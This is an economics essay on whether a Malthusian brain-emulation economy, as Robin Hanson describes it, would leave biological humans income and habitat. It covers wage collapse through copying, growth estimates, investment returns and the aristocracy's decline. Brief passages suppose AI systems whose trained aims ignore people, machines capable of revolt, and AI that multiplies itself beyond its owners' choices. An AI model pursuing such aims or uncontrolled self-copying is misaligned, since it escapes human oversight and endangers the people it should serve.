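# Whether a Malthusian Emulation Economy Would Preserve Habitats for Biological Humans

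## What an emulation economy is and why human survival in it is in question

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. In an emulation economy, ems do most of the work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sketched such an economy in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and described it in more detail in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects ems to take nearly all jobs from biological humans, but he also expects those humans to do rather well because they will own investments in a very fast-growing economy.

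Besides income, biological humans need a habitat: the land, food supply, air, water and climate that keep them alive. Every economy so far has had to leave much of that habitat intact because its workers would have died without it. Ems, by contrast, need space for their computers and power to run them.

### Turning a brain into a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of emulating a brain. Researchers first record living neurons to learn how they respond to their inputs. They then map the wiring, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, and software traces each neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) through the stack. Finally, programmers build a model with the same neurons and connections, run it, and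 give it a real or virtual body through which it can sense and act. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer moves a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. The engineers would need a good model of each small part of the brain, but not a theory of thought.

An emulation matches what a system does by reproducing the internal causes, while a simulation only matches what the system does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, its answer will probably be made up. An emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

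Three properties of ems matter here. The first is that they can be copied. Anyone with an em's file and spare hardware can make another em with all the original's memories and skills up to that moment, so a firm could train one em as a lawyer and run a million copies of her.

Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and he takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. An em at that speed experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year.

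An em needs hardware, electricity and cooling, but not food or air. Hanson imagines em cities where pipes may bring in slurries of ice and carry out water near boiling point, with the hardware running at about that temperature. Ems that can run this hot would have no bodily reason to care about the weather outside.

### Malthus, and what subsistence means

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. When wages rise above what a family needs, more children survive and grow up to compete for the same land and jobs. Wages then fall until hunger, disease or later marriage stops the growth. A Malthusian economy is one in which the population of workers grows until wages reach subsistence, which is just enough to keep a worker going. Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived at this level, as did almost all animals. Industrial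 societies escaped because output grew faster than population. Copying would end that escape, since the em population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware, and competition among copies would drive wages down towards the cost of running them.

A human body needs food, water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature every day, and it can't reduce those needs much. An em has to pay for hardware rent, power and cooling, but it can lower that bill by running more slowly. Scott Alexander's 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives an example in which a year at human speed costs $100 and an em has only $10 in savings. At a thousandth of human speed, the year costs ten cents, which a bond paying 1% on the $10 covers indefinitely. The em experiences only about one week every twenty years, but it survives, whereas a human with too little money has no such option.

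### Hanson's picture, and its time limit

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson describes an emulation economy in which all humans must quickly retire, though collectively they are rich and get richer fast. Ems, most of them copies of the best few hundred humans, earn barely enough to exist. They crowd into a few cities, leaving the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while."

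Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two by the calendar, and says he does not know what comes after it. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, but it is a small part of the life a forty-year-old human has left. So even if Hanson is right about everything in that period, he has not shown that a biological human alive at its start would live to die of old age.

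His growth estimate adds to the worry. He estimates that the em economy's total output would double about every month or less. At one doubling a month, output would grow 4,096-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in two. Land use and heat need not grow as fast as output, because an economy can grow partly by getting more value out of the same materials. Still, a settlement that leaves most of the planet alone at first may look very different a year or two later.

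Hanson writes that human outcomes are harder to predict because humans are marginal to the em world. He compares humans to today's retirees, who no longer work but whom younger people rarely kill or rob. He also grants that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans and slow em retirees can expect to live.

### Five conditions for survival

The claim that humans would keep somewhere to live is really several claims joined together. For it to hold, five things must all be true:

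1. Humans own assets before their wages vanish.
2. Those assets keep pace, so that human income does not fall behind the prices of what humans must buy.
3. Humans can buy or keep enough land and food.
4. The law protects their property, both from thieves and from changes in the law itself.
5. The surrounding air, water and climate stay livable.

The argument fails if any one of its five conditions fails. A family with a large portfolio and sound title to its farm still dies if the air there becomes too hot to work in, and clean air would not save a family that owned only its labour. The overall claim is therefore weaker than it looks when each condition is considered separately. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

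These conditions are probably not independent, which could help or hurt humans. Rich humans could hire lawyers and lobbyists to help meet the fourth condition, and a legal system that protects property might also restrain pollution. But a government that wanted human land badly enough might both relax the pollution rules and rewrite the property rules.

These conditions can also hold for some people and fail for others. When Hanson says that humans would be rich, he means collectively. In his 1994 essay, he argues that most individuals who do not become ems would gain if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and if ems paid a large enough part of their wages to service those loans. He concedes that many people may fail to diversify even where they can, and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. He suggests taxing ems and their copies and giving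 the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. That could rescue people who start with nothing, but it relies more heavily on the fourth condition, because the payments would last only as long as the law that grants them.

Alexander's *Book Review* gives one reason humans could be in danger even if nobody hates them, which is that the economy may stop needing them. An economy now needs humans as labourers, investors and consumers. But machines can take over the labour, trading algorithms already push out human investors, and many buyers are companies or governments. Alexander imagines this ending with banks run by algorithms lending to companies run by algorithms, which make goods for one another with no humans involved. He presents this as a direction an economy could move in and does not show that Hanson's would go that far. It might not, since ems are themselves consumers with human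 tastes. A milder worry remains, because no part of an em economy's output would depend on biological humans staying alive.

### AI came first

Hanson based this scenario on a forecast about which technologies would arrive first. His 1994 essay starts from the possibility that artificial intelligence is so hard that engineers learn to copy a mind before they learn to design one. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appear. Alexander objected at the time that inventors usually get a technology working before they understand the biological version, citing the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

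As Alexander expected, capable AI has arrived before anyone has emulated a human brain or even mapped its wiring. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. The original release included 104 cells that experts had fully checked, out of roughly 16,000 in that piece.

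Max Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the nearest thing to a human brain model comes from Fudan University in China. In 2024, researchers there simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, so the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

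Fly emulation is further along. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems ran a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons in a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the replica cannot form memories, because the model includes no rules for changing its connections. This is a serious gap for an emulation economy, because a worker who cannot remember the start of a task is not worth copying. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human emulation "likely a few decades away".

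Hardware is a further obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. It projects that all the AI hardware in the world will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, which could run 2,000 ems at the memo's middle figure of 20,000 chips each. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, the subsistence wage of one em is $40,000 an hour. Costs would have to fall about a thousandfold before ems could undercut a human who earns $40 an hour, so ems may be "as cheap as software" to copy, but not yet to run. The memo's calculation is rough and relies on AI assistance, and better methods could reduce the number of chips needed.

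Most of Hanson's argument does not depend on brain emulation, so none of this refutes it. The argument needs workers that owners can copy cheaply, that can do nearly any job, and that run on electricity. AI systems already meet the first and third requirements and are moving towards the second. Hanson made the connection to AI himself in two footnotes to the 1994 essay. He advised readers to prepare for AI as they would for ems, by diversifying their assets, and he extended his warning against treating ems as property to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

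The two cases differ mainly in where the workers' values come from. An em begins as a copy of a particular person, so it remembers that person's parents, has friends who are still biological, and keeps the person's habits about promises and theft. An AI system gets its aims from training, and they may or may not include any concern for people. Hanson's case for human safety rests partly on what ems inherit from humans. He expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, though not respect, and he argues that groups who live and work together rarely turn on each other.

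Ems would start closer to human values than an AI system necessarily would, but they are not guaranteed to stay close. Hanson expects selection to favour the few ems with the most extreme values, those willing to work for the lowest wages, and he thinks values could change very fast under that pressure. Errors in the emulation could also change them. The LessWrong memo suggests that if engineers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, an em might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a different personality and emotional control.

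AI could also turn out better for humans than ems would. In Hanson's picture, ems are people who earn and own things, whereas a loyal AI system would work for its owner. Hanson compares a person with such systems to someone who owns a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves, who would have little reason to work except for pleasure. The comparison assumes that the AI is loyal and that the person owns some.

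## How copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind

Machines have taken over jobs for two centuries, yet wages have mostly risen, so Hanson has to explain why copying minds would be different. His explanation starts with one worker who agrees to be copied.

### The contract lawyer

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends mainly on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living.

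If lawyers earn well above the lowest income the original lawyer would accept for a copy of herself, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and collect repayment from its wages. The original and each copy can then decide to copy themselves again. Every copy is one more lawyer looking for work, so the wage falls, and copying stops only when the wage reaches that minimum.

Most ems might refuse such offers, but this would make little difference. A few humans willing to work for very little can't pull down everyone's pay because they can fill only a few jobs, whereas one willing em can be copied to fill all of them. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing lawyers that they can't conspire to keep wages high. The number of lawyers then rises, many of the earlier ones lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of the same woman.

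Wages would take longer to fall in some jobs. Early ems would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. Copies of one person also tend to think alike, which is a handicap in creative work. But lenders can pay for copies to learn a trade that no em has trained for, if the wage covers the cost of learning the job as well as the cost of living.

Talent would also stop earning a premium. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced on the economics site Econlib, Hanson writes that the best lawyer would be as plentiful as any other kind of em. Pay would still vary to cover training costs, but for little other reason. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

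### Selection for workers who accept little

Lenders would speed up the fall in wages. They would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, because those people can repay a loan out of a low wage. Hanson suggests that they might also refuse to lend to an em if any of her copies had deliberately defaulted. Selection on human values is slow because children take years to raise and differ from their parents. Neither is true of copies, so selection on em values would be faster.

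Hanson expects selection to favor ems who earn the highest long-run return on what they spend, whether on copies, skills or leisure. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of total wealth, but so would ems who copy themselves for its own sake, because many of their copies would not earn enough to cover their costs. Successful ems would not be as poor as possible, because they would keep any comfort that makes them work better and give up only the rest. They would probably also be relaxed about death, since an em who thinks of losing a short-lived copy as like forgetting a party can take risks that others would turn down.

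Hanson expects that ems can hold wages up a little, though less than they would like. Wages could be 1% or 50% above subsistence. The difference matters a lot to an em, but whether it matters to a biological human depends on how an em's upkeep compares with a human's.

### A worked example

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, puts the cost of a server with eight AI chips at $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. The server performs about 30 million billion calculations a second. The series uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that one million billion a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain, so one server could run 30 minds at about $14,200 each.

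Suppose the hardware lasts five years, interest is 5% and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Running one mind for a year then costs about $2,830 in depreciation, $710 in interest and $350 in electricity, or about $3,900 in total.

Suppose that 100,000 human contract lawyers earn $150,000 each, and that clients will spend the same $15 billion a year on contract work whatever it costs per hour. The first copies earn close to $150,000 and can pay off their hardware in about five weeks, so lenders are keen to fund more. By the time there are about 3.85 million lawyers, the wage has fallen by 97%, to $3,900.

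If food costs $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, this wage would just about feed a human lawyer and leave almost nothing for rent or medicine. The em's wage would fall below the cost of feeding a human as hardware got cheaper than it is today, but it also depends on the interest rate. Investors who could double their money every year elsewhere would want a return of about 70% a year (continuously compounded) on em hardware.

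| Price of hardware | Yearly cost of one em at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 70% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | $3,900 (7% above the food bill) | $13,100 (3.6 times the food bill) |
| A quarter of today's | $1,240 (66% below) | $3,540 (3% below) |
| One thirty-second of today's | $460 (87% below) | $750 (79% below) |

If hardware prices halve every two years, the second row is four years away and the third is ten.

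Carlsmith's estimate is the least certain number here, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. It also covers only the computing needed to match what a brain does, and copying a brain's workings in detail could take far more. If a mind needed 40 times as much computing, it would cost more than the human lawyer and nobody would copy it. The LessWrong memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour for an em is far higher still. The example therefore fits AI systems better than ems for now. An AI system that needs no rest could do the lawyer's 2,000 working hours for about $890.

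*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that robots and computers together could replace a human worker at roughly 8% of the current wage. For someone on $30 an hour, that is $2.40 an hour, or $4,800 for a full working year, which few people in a rich country could live on.

### Why machines raise wages first and lower them later

The lawyer's story covers one profession. To see what happens across a whole economy, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds intelligent machines to a standard growth model. Its production function is

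Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines smart enough to replace them, U. A worker earns what one extra worker would add to output, which is αY/L.

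At first, intelligent machines cost too much and U is zero, so the wage is αY/H. Better computers raise output while the number of humans changes slowly, so wages rise. Hanson explains the wage growth of the last two centuries this way.

Eventually a machine costs less to own than a worker earns. Investors then buy machines until the two are equal:

wage = (I + d) · P

Here P is the price of the machine, I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which the price is falling. The owner has to earn interest on the purchase and recover the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. If I and d are steady, the wage is proportional to P. When computer prices halve every two years, so do wages, and humans doing the same work have to accept the same pay.

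Meanwhile, growth in total output rises in Hanson's figures from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Since output grows at 45% a year while wages fall at about 35%, the workforce has to grow at about 80% a year, and nearly all the new workers are machines.

In the simple model, machines replace human workers all at once. In a second version, Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and machines take over the jobs with the smallest advantage first. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares this to water rising over a landscape. Each job machines take makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so people in those jobs can do well for a long time. But if humans have a similar advantage in most jobs, a small further advance lets machines take nearly all of them. Ems would create this situation because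 they would be about as good as humans at almost everything. Wages can keep rising if there are some jobs that machines cannot take over, however cheap machines become.

### When wages would not fall

Automation alone need not lower wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with an economy where machines can do everything humans can and output is the sum of what each group produces. The human wage stays the same however many machines there are. They compare this to immigration by people with the same skills as the locals, which leaves wages unchanged once investment has caught up. If the machines are even slightly different from humans, people can specialise in what they do relatively well, and their wages rise quickly.

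Wages can fall for two reasons. One is that humans need tools and buildings to be productive, and cheap robots draw investment away from those tools and buildings. In Trammell and Korinek's version of Hanson's model, wages fall unless general technology improves faster than the rate at which robots improve multiplied by capital's share of output. If that share is a third and robots per dollar double every two years, technology has to improve by about 12% a year to keep wages level, compared with the 1% that Hanson's model assumes.

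The other reason is that some inputs, such as land, are in fixed supply, so each extra worker has less to work with. If machines substitute perfectly for humans and all progress goes into machines, wages fall. But if land earns 5% of income, wages still rise unless substitutability is above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such close substitution is probably the most important assumption in the wage argument. Ems come closer to meeting it than other AI, since an em of a lawyer has the lawyer's own skills, with few gaps for a human to fill.

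People may also pay extra for work done by a human. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples. In Hanson's model, if exclusively human work keeps an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, human wages rise along with world output, which still doubles every 27 months. But if most other wages have gone, customers would have to pay for this work mainly with money from capital.

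### Humans and machines on the same land

Hanson's model holds human population growth fixed, but *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) lets the human and machine populations both grow or shrink according to what they can afford. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. In the paper's main example, their labour is interchangeable and both need an input in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

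Suppose only humans exist and their numbers have grown until income just covers upkeep. If land earns 5% of output, the average human gets 95% of their income from work and 5% from rent. A machine that owns no land must cover its upkeep from its wage alone, so it can survive only if it does about 5% more work per dollar of upkeep than a human. Once machines pass that point, they multiply, and in the long run the wage for a given amount of work settles at what it costs a machine to do it.

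This fall in wages doesn't have to hurt humans. If humans own all the land, they collect all the rent, and the machines make the land more productive. Korinek notes that the machines in this case could be slaves or "emancipated but broke". The outcome is different if machines can own land.

Korinek then lets machine productivity grow without limit. Human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if machines have no property rights, so that humans keep all the rent, if machines have no use for any of the scarce inputs that go into human necessities, or if machines depend on something that only human labour can provide. The second exception looks unlikely for ems, which need energy and somewhere to put their hardware, and copying human minds would remove the third.

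### Could output double every month?

The faster the copies multiply, the less time humans would have to prepare. Hanson bases his estimate of one month on two arguments, which Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, quotes in a critical review on Econlib (2016).

Hanson uses 3D printers to estimate how fast factories can reproduce their own value. Some can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

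His other argument extrapolates from history. According to his figures in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging and every 900 years under farming, and output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold at the first change and 60-fold at the second. Hanson says another such jump would mean doubling every week to month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his figures imply somewhat slower growth than he states. Two transitions are also very little evidence for predicting a third.

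Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly and slow humans have to finish. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed those eras, but people overcame them, and a city or nation that overcame the next set might dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. Even if ems arrive, he gives monthly doubling a one-in-a-million chance.

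I think Caplan is too confident, but he has a point about delays. If a factory takes six months to build, an economy that doubles monthly will have grown 64-fold by the time it opens. Its owners would have done better with almost any investment that paid off sooner.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* measures some of these bottlenecks, using US government tables that record how much steel, machinery, power and other inputs each of 398 industries needs from the others. With today's production methods, full automation and all output reinvested, the economy could double in about a year. That remains roughly true after allowing for construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes roughly one to two years. Redesigning production around cheap machine labour shortens the minimum doubling time to four to eight months.

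Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that better technology might eventually let physical labour double in days or weeks, but that relies on nanotechnology nobody has built. Energy also limits growth. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains, if a solar panel takes ten days to produce the energy needed to make it, that delay limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow.

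So a doubling time of around a year has much better support than one of a month. Growth would still be about 15 times faster than today and wages could still collapse, but people would have years rather than months to notice their pay falling and buy some assets. Slower growth also means lower interest rates, which make ems cheaper. At monthly doubling, investors would want a return of over 800% a year, and the em lawyer in the example would cost about $121,000 a year until hardware prices fell.

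### Why anyone would want more copies

In an Econlib comment on Caplan's posts, Bill Woolsey asked what all these ems would produce, and for whom. Malthus's workers multiplied because people want sex and families, but copying an em is not a side effect of anything enjoyable. Woolsey also asked why biological humans, if they own the economy, would spend its resources on ever more ems.

Hanson answered on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. This describes the output but doesn't explain why owners would pay for it. The contract lawyer example is a better explanation. Lenders want interest and clients want cheap contracts, so the number of lawyers rises until another copy would be unprofitable, even though nobody in the example wants a large population.

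Woolsey's objection does have force against growth that goes on forever. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* made the same point by asking who would buy a car every other day. If human owners run out of things to want, investment should slow. Other readers replied that arms races and grand ideological projects have no natural limit. Competition between owners also matters. In the series' example, if one of two equal countries reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

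Machines could also provide the demand themselves. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) shows that an economy in which machines produce only for machines is possible. Such an economy could arise without the owners choosing it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for humans or more AI. If a few machines happen to favor making copies, the next generation will include more machines like them, unless somebody removes them.

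Satisfied owners would not keep human wages from falling. If they wanted less output, they would need fewer workers of every kind, but each remaining em would still cost the same to run, and a human would still have to compete with that price.

### Limiting the number of copies

Ems would have good reason to limit copying. In the worked example, a cartel that held the number of lawyers at one million would earn $15,000 a year for each of them, almost four times what they cost to run. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise decisions about how many to make, partly to recover the cost of training the original. This could work if only one family were good at contract law. If several were, any of them could offer lawyers at $14,000, take the others' clients and still make about $10,000 on each copy. Even if the cartel held, human lawyers would earn only a tenth of what they used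 to.

Governments could try to ban copying, or to allow only ems who start life with enough wealth to live on. Hanson doubts such rules would last. Without a world government, some country would permit copying, and even with one, people might copy in secret. He argues in IEEE Spectrum that only "global and draconian enforcement" could prevent a large black market, because cheap workers would be worth so much. He also thinks it would make little difference to wages whether ems were enslaved or free, since a slave's owner would have to pay for the same hardware and power as a free em.

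Secret copying on a large scale may be harder than he suggests. The 3.85 million lawyers in the example would need about 128,000 servers drawing 1.5 gigawatts, which is difficult to hide from an electricity company. A determined government could probably find most of them. It would have much less control over ems abroad, who could send their contracts in as ordinary files. To protect its own lawyers' wages, a country would have to block foreign ems' legal work as well as keep out the ems themselves.

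## Living on investments when human labour earns nothing

Once wages have fallen to the cost of running hardware, biological humans can survive only on income from property. Hanson thinks most humans could do this comfortably. In a talk about his book, he says that humans start out owning all the capital, so if the economy doubles every month, their capital does too.

Ems would destroy most of the value of human capital, meaning a person's training and ability to earn wages. But total wealth also includes buildings, company shares and the earning power of the ems themselves, and in his 1994 essay Hanson expects the total to rise, leaving enough to make everyone better off. Whether a particular person gains would depend on what they owned beforehand.

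### Collecting part of the ems' wages

The contract lawyer example shows why Hanson wants humans' investments to include shares in the firms that lend to ems. At 5% interest, lenders receive about 18 cents of every dollar that clients pay the em lawyers, and most of the rest replaces worn-out machines. If lenders require a 70% return, they fund fewer ems and receive 76 cents of every dollar. To replace a $150,000 salary with interest on these loans, a human lawyer would need to lend $3 million at 5%, or about $214,000 at 70%.

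Humans can live on their investments only if ems repay what they owe. Hanson suggests that lenders could make loans to a whole family of copies rather than to individual ems, if the law allows it.

He advises people alive now to put money into mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages for other assets. He worries that tax laws push people to put too much of their wealth into a house, and says anyone who can't diversify should save more. Even those who follow this advice should expect their descendants to hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as a "rich but marginalized lineage".

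Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, objects to the word "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, he argues, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He thinks humans in Hanson's scenario would be in the same position.

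Humans might be wealthy without being in charge. When a reader of Caplan's post suggested that humans would control the ems, Hanson pointed out that stockholders have little control over public firms today. Managers know far more about a firm than its investors do. An investor who has followed Hanson's advice and owns a small share in each of ten thousand firms also has little reason to study any one of them.

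The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a much poorer retirement in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence*. Most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that exist by then. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the book, calls this possible but not especially likely. It takes three conditions for humans to do well from Bostrom's earlier chapters: they own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and don't grow too much in number.

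Population growth matters little while the economy is booming. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate a population grows about 4.5-fold each generation, whereas an economy that doubles every year grows 33-million-fold in 25 years. Population would matter more if economic growth slowed, or if artificial wombs and robot nannies let one person raise thousands of children.

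### How much capital a person needs

Fast growth lowers the capital a person needs to live on. Suppose someone spends $20,000 a year at today's prices, and her investments earn a return equal to the economy's growth rate. If she spends half of her returns and reinvests the rest, she needs starting capital of $40,000 divided by the annual growth rate.

| The economy doubles every | Yearly return, continuously compounded | Starting wealth needed |
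|---|---|---|
| 15 years (roughly today) | 4.6% | $866,000 |
| Year | 69% | $57,700 |
| Month | 832% | $4,800 |

In Hanson's economy, then, a person could retire for good on savings that would last about three months today.

But at these returns, a small difference in starting wealth can determine whether someone grows rich or runs out of money. If investments double every month, a person needs about $2,400 to cover spending of $20,000 a year from returns alone. At that level of spending, someone who starts with $1,000 has to sell assets and runs out of money in about three and a half weeks, while someone who starts with $3,000 has about $10 billion after two years. If investments double every year, the amount needed is about $29,000, and someone who starts with $10,000 runs out in about seven months.

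These calculations leave out fees, taxes and bad luck. They also assume that food and housing will cost no more than they do today. Whether that is true is a separate question about land and energy.

### Getting richer while owning less of the world

If the economy doubles every month, it grows 2^24-fold in two years, or about 16.8 million-fold. Suppose a human earns the same return as everyone else but steadily spends half of it, while other owners reinvest everything. Her wealth then doubles every two months. After two years she has 2^12, or 4,096, times her starting wealth, but her share of the economy has fallen to 1/4,096 of what it was.

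More generally, if an owner fails to reinvest a fraction s of each return, then after n doublings of the economy

wealth = starting wealth × 2^((1 − s)n)

share = starting share × 2^(−sn)

| Part of each return not reinvested | Wealth after 24 doublings | Share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.2 million times the start | 85% of the start |
| 10% | 3.2 million times | 19% |
| 50% | 4,096 times | 1/4,096 |
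| 90% | 5.3 times | 1/3.2 million |
| 100% | Unchanged | 1/16.8 million |

Only the number of doublings matters here, so with yearly doubling the same table describes 24 years.

A person's level of wealth, together with prices, determines whether she can pay for things the economy can make more of, such as medicine or clothes. Her share of total wealth determines how she fares when she bids against other owners for something nobody can make more of, such as a particular valley. She could become 4,096 times richer and still be outbid every time if her share fell far enough. Her share also affects her weight in shareholder votes and in politics.

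Humans as a group can lose most of their share of wealth without anyone stealing from them. If humans start with 99% of all wealth and spend half their returns, while ems start with 1% and reinvest everything, the human share falls below half after about 13 months and to 2.4% after two years.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar outcome for AI systems that keep their own earnings. The systems respect human property, and both they and humans accumulate capital, but the human share still shrinks towards zero because the AI economy grows much faster. Inequality among humans might even fall, since they would all belong to the same stagnant part of the world economy.

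Humans could avoid much of this loss of share by being frugal. If investments double every month, a person who starts with $100,000 and never spends more than $20,000 a year keeps about 98% of her starting share of wealth, because her living costs soon become tiny compared with her returns. Her share collapses only if her spending rises along with her wealth.

Many people would probably let their spending rise. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that in an economy that runs on capital, nearly everything eventually belongs to those who start out richest, save the most and take enough risk to grow without going bankrupt. Successful families of ems would tend to have these habits, so humans who wanted to keep their share would have to compete with them at saving.

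### When returns leak to whoever does the work

A frugal owner could still fall behind if she doesn't receive the full return on her capital. This could happen if the most valuable kinds of capital change. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways then offered much higher returns, and people could keep building more of them. Even someone who owned most of the farmland had no claim on these new assets. In an em economy, the best assets might be server halls, trained minds or something not yet invented.

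Diversification is the obvious remedy, but nobody can buy a share of everything. An ordinary index fund holds shares in large public companies. Trammell and Patel point out that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms, usually still private, that take customers from older ones. The new firms' founders, early employees and a few large investors collect most of the gains. Private firms now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small investors get some of the gains from private firms indirectly, because public companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones such as OpenAI.

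Picking the winners in advance may be no easier. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Scott Alexander points out that people might have expected IBM to get rich from the computing revolution and Yahoo from the internet, but neither did. He prefers index funds because the potential gains are so large that it would be silly to miss them by trying to be clever.

Investors may also know too little to demand a full return. A landlord who has rented to farmers for generations knows what a field yields and can charge most of it as rent. He doesn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner keeps more of the profit. The knowledge gap would be much wider between a human investor and a firm whose managers think 1,000 times faster than she does.

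If growth never ends, humans will eventually lose their share unless they capture all of the gains, but how fast they lose it depends on how much leaks away. A leak works like spending in the formula above. If half of all returns leak away, the human share halves every two doublings of the economy. If 1% leaks away, the share halves every 100 doublings, by which time the economy would be about 10^30 times larger, and it is hard to see how an economy on one planet could ever grow that much.

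Competition should keep the leak fairly small in most jobs, since ems who earn barely more than their upkeep can save little. Founders, managers and others with scarce knowledge could keep more. Trammell and Patel expect entrepreneurship to stop creating new fortunes once entrepreneurs are machines with owners, because the owners would collect the founders' profits. That reasoning fits loyal AI systems but not Hanson's ems, who own themselves and can found their own companies.

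### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The main historical example of leakage is the European aristocracy. Before industrialisation, a small landowning class held most of the capital and ran most governments. Industry needed enormous investments, so landowners should have been in an ideal position to profit from it. Yet within two centuries they had become a minor presence in Europe, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

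Most descendants of the French nobility don't live on rents today. That class had up to 300,000 members before the revolution, around 1% of the population. People who argue that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich usually have British peers in mind, and there were never many of those. In 1707 there were 168 English and 154 Scottish peers. Looking only at families who still have a title and an estate makes the aristocracy seem better at keeping its wealth than it was.

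Even so, the British peers are a useful test because courts recorded the wealth they left when they died. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reviews the standard explanation for their decline, which attributes it to lavish spending, disdain for commerce and a fall in farmland values from the 1870s. If that were right, the peers would much resemble humans in an emulation economy who held on to the wrong assets.

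The records don't support that explanation very well. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* found that the peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, and found no link between that wealth and the price of farmland. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, which reports the same research, the average peer's wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million.

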